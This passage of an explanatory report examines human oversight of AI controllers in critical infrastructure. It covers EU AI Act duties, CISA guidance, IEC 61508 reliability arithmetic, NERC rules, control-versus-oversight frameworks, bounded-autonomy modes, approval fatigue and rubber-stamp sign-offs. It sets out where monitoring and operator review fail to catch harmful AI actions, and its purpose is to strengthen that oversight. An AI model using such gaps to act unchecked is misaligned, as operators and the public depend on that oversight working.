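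That argument does not cover a dangerous action that breaks no written limit, because an operator who cannot recognise the danger has no reason to press the button. The system would have the features Article 14 describes but would not achieve the article's purpose.

Regulators have not had to decide whether this is enough. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

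### Advice for industrial plants

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is more specific about plants. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. It advises the owners of critical infrastructure but is not a law.

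It warns that models can become less accurate when a production process changes, and that false alarms can distract operators. It also warns that people may miss a safety problem if the AI misses it, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. An operator who has lost those skills may hesitate to switch off a controller, because they would then have to run the equipment themselves.

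CISA and its partners acknowledge that a model's decisions may be hard to understand, which would make it hard to audit the model or correct its errors. They recommend staff education and monitoring to address this. Training can teach an engineer what kinds of mistakes a model tends to make, but it can't help much with a decision that nobody at the plant knows how to judge.

The agencies also call for failsafe mechanisms, so they do not rely on people alone. But most of the AI systems they give as examples in plant supervision detect faults, predict when maintenance is needed or recommend actions. An operator usually has more time to consider a maintenance warning than a setpoint that changes every five minutes.

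### What engineering standards expect of a person

Functional safety engineering deals with equipment meant to prevent accidents, such as automatic shutdown systems. Its basic international standard, IEC 61508, grades this equipment by how rarely it fails. For equipment that seldom has to act, level 2 means it fails between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times it is needed.

Suppose a controller's mistakes would burst a vessel once every ten years if nothing intervened. An automatic shutdown that fails one time in 100 reduces this to once every 1,000 years. In the process industries, engineers often assume that a trained operator fails to respond correctly to a clear alarm about one time in ten. If the operator and the shutdown fail independently, the vessel bursts about once every 10,000 years.

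Engineers count the operator's response as a safeguard here, but the task is narrow. An alarm signals high pressure, and the operator knows which valve to open and has enough time to open it. The operator does not have to judge the controller's strategy, so a more capable controller does not make the task harder. But the operator may have to do it more often. If the new controller saves energy by running closer to the pressure limit and causes one dangerous rise a year instead of one every ten years, the expected burst rate with the same protection goes from once in 10,000 years to once in 1,000.

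The calculation also fails if the alarm and the shutdown share a faulty sensor. Standards therefore strongly emphasize keeping each layer of protection independent of the controller and of the other layers.

According to Sharma and Pursiainen, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses using safety functions without AI to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) covers whether people can observe a system and take control of it, how the system reacts to uncertainty, and how engineers verify these properties. A takeover test can show that control passes to the operator within ten seconds, but not that the operator will know when to take over.

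The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets grid standards that require certified operators in real-time control rooms and require companies to maintain the relays that disconnect faulty equipment. These rules predate learned controllers. According to Mondaq, it is an open question whether a violation caused by an AI system's decision leads to the same enforcement as one caused by a person's.

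NERC's cybersecurity standards may restrict learned controllers more than its rules about people do. The standards require companies to manage changes to important systems and assess their vulnerabilities, which Mondaq expects to be difficult when models change often. A grid controller retrained daily, as BCOOLER was, might need these checks daily.

### Control and oversight

Laws, standards and operators' documents use "oversight" for several different activities. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes two of them, which it calls control and oversight. Control means operational measures taken before or while a system runs to prevent failures, such as a safety filter. Oversight means reviewing what the system did, as in a monthly review of engine wear, or setting policy for it, in order to detect failures, repair the damage and encourage people to prevent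 further failures.

An operator who watches a controller and can override it exercises some oversight and some control. Manheim and Homewood call this active oversight. It prevents harm only if the operator understands the system and can intervene in time. Some systems, such as a car's fuel injection, act too fast for this, and others are too poorly understood.

Both kinds of oversight depend on detecting failures. More reviewers can make up for one person's lapse of attention, but Manheim and Homewood argue that further review does not help when people do not understand enough to detect a certain kind of failure. They also criticise what they see as the AI Act's assumption that oversight works.

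They propose that companies document each method of supervision, including the conditions it needs and how it can fail. For a cooling plant, two entries might look like this:

| | Operator's override | Temperature filter |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | While the plant runs | At every step, under limits set beforehand |
| Risk it addresses | Harm that no written limit covers | Water above 45°F |
| Role of people | Watch and intervene | Choose the limit and maintain the sensor |
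| Conditions it needs | The operator recognises the harm in time | The sensor is accurate |
| How it can fail | The harmful action looks like a clever one | The sensor reads low |
| How people review it | Count justified and unjustified overrides | Calibrate the sensor and test the filter |

A company that filled in the middle column honestly would have to explain how it knows its operators recognise harm. Manheim and Homewood say that saying there is a human in the loop is not evidence of meaningful supervision. They also accept that for some risks no method of supervision may be sufficient, which would be a reason not to use the system where those risks arise.

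### Bounded autonomy

Sharma and Pursiainen try to match the degree of supervision to the task. Their paper concentrates on robots in critical infrastructure, but its four modes also apply to controllers:

| Mode | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set safety limits and fallbacks beforehand | Balancing electrical loads within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Supervise and take over if necessary | Steady operation, predictive maintenance |
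| Human in the loop | Approve the action before it happens | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and rules for escalation | Managing a crisis |

An infrastructure system could use several modes at once or switch between them. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that neither full automation nor a simple override is enough, because AI may fail in situations outside its training, and stress and too much information impair human judgement.

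The paper proposes choosing among its four modes by the complexity of the task, the consequences of an error, the time available and the strengths of people and machines. Evidence from control rooms suggests giving more weight to whether a person can judge the proposal at all. The paper gives reconfiguring a service as an example of work that needs approval beforehand. Approval protects the grid if the operator can check the plan in a simulator, as at TenneT, but may only add delay if the plan is too complicated to check in time. The paper is a conceptual proposal and does not test the modes on operators.

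Companies that deploy AI agents for computer work face a similar choice, because their agents take too many actions for a person to approve each one. Singapore's model framework for such agents recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything outside limits the user has set. In a plant, requiring approval for irreversible actions is sensible because operators can't undo them once the results reveal a mistake. Requiring it for unusual behaviour works less well if the controller beats established practice by departing from it, because operators would have to review the decisions they are least able to judge, and probably many of them.

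Frequent requests for approval can also weaken the review. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have warned the American standards agency about approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests start to accept them without scrutiny. In Anthropic's own measurements, experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupted them more often. These users were supervising software tasks, so the results may not apply to a control room.

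### What utilities can reconstruct

Review after the event requires records. The expert mentioned earlier doubted that most utilities could reconstruct an AI system's decisions. Although this was an opinion rather than a count, it suggests that many companies could not carry out the reviews these documents assume. Wilden also reports that outputs people cannot audit are holding back wider use.

Readings and actions are fairly easy to save. To repeat the calculation and reconstruct why BCOOLER chose a setting, an engineer would also need that day's version of its ten networks, the constraints then in force, and a note of whether the setting was an experiment. A language model is harder to replay because engineers usually build in some randomness, as CISA and its partners point out, so the utility would have to save the original output.

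A complete record can show whether an accident followed from a wrong sensor reading or a wrong prediction, which engineers need to know before they repair the system. It does not show that a decision was good.

Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that in the EU, the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Piernot's examples are hiring, credit and customer service, but a utility that buys its controller from a supplier could have the same problem. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. It also gives some people affected by such systems a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but this right does not cover critical infrastructure.

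American regulators have only begun to examine how utilities use AI. As of August 2026, no state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq. Arizona's commission had opened an inquiry and asked electricity, gas and water companies how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. New York's regulators announced their own monitoring in September. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service as uses, which are mostly far from superhuman control.

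Grid operators have been cautious too. *AI for the Grid*, from the American policy institute CSIS, cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of grid operators used AI to manage and plan their assets, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. They preferred software that advises. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes such advice as a way to make faster and better-informed decisions. Speed is useful in an emergency, but some of the time saved may come from operators checking less.

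### The case for and against a human signature

CSIS recommends keeping people involved in critical decisions for the sake of accountability. An engineer who must sign for a switching plan has a personal reason to examine it, and investigators have someone to question afterwards. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, says that reducing human oversight can leave people with less understanding of how AI affects the grid. An operator who regularly reviews plans may be better prepared to take over.

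The other main reason to require an operator's signature is that the operator may know local facts, such as the repair crew's paper permit. The signature is useful when the approval procedure leads the operator to look for such facts.

Accountability does not require an operator to sign off on every action. NERC's penalties depend partly on a company's compliance record and on whether it reported the violation itself, so a regulator can hold the company responsible without blaming the operator on duty. Requiring sign-off may even shift blame to an operator who had no realistic chance of spotting the mistake.

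Approval by an operator can also give false assurance. Manheim and Homewood describe people employed to approve decisions a computer has already made as a "veneer" of oversight on an automated process. If an operator spent 15 seconds approving each of BCOOLER's 288 daily decisions, the work would take 72 minutes a day. After a year, the owner could show an auditor 105,120 approvals. The number would be the same even if the operator had clicked without looking, but the owner might conclude from it that the plant needs fewer limits and inspections.

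A signature means more when the person signing can check what it covers. An operator could sign that no crew is working on a line before the controller energises it. An engineer could sign for the temperature limit, the sensor's calibration and the tests of a new policy version. The engineer would also need the authority to tighten the limit when the sensor is in doubt, even if that reduces the controller's savings.
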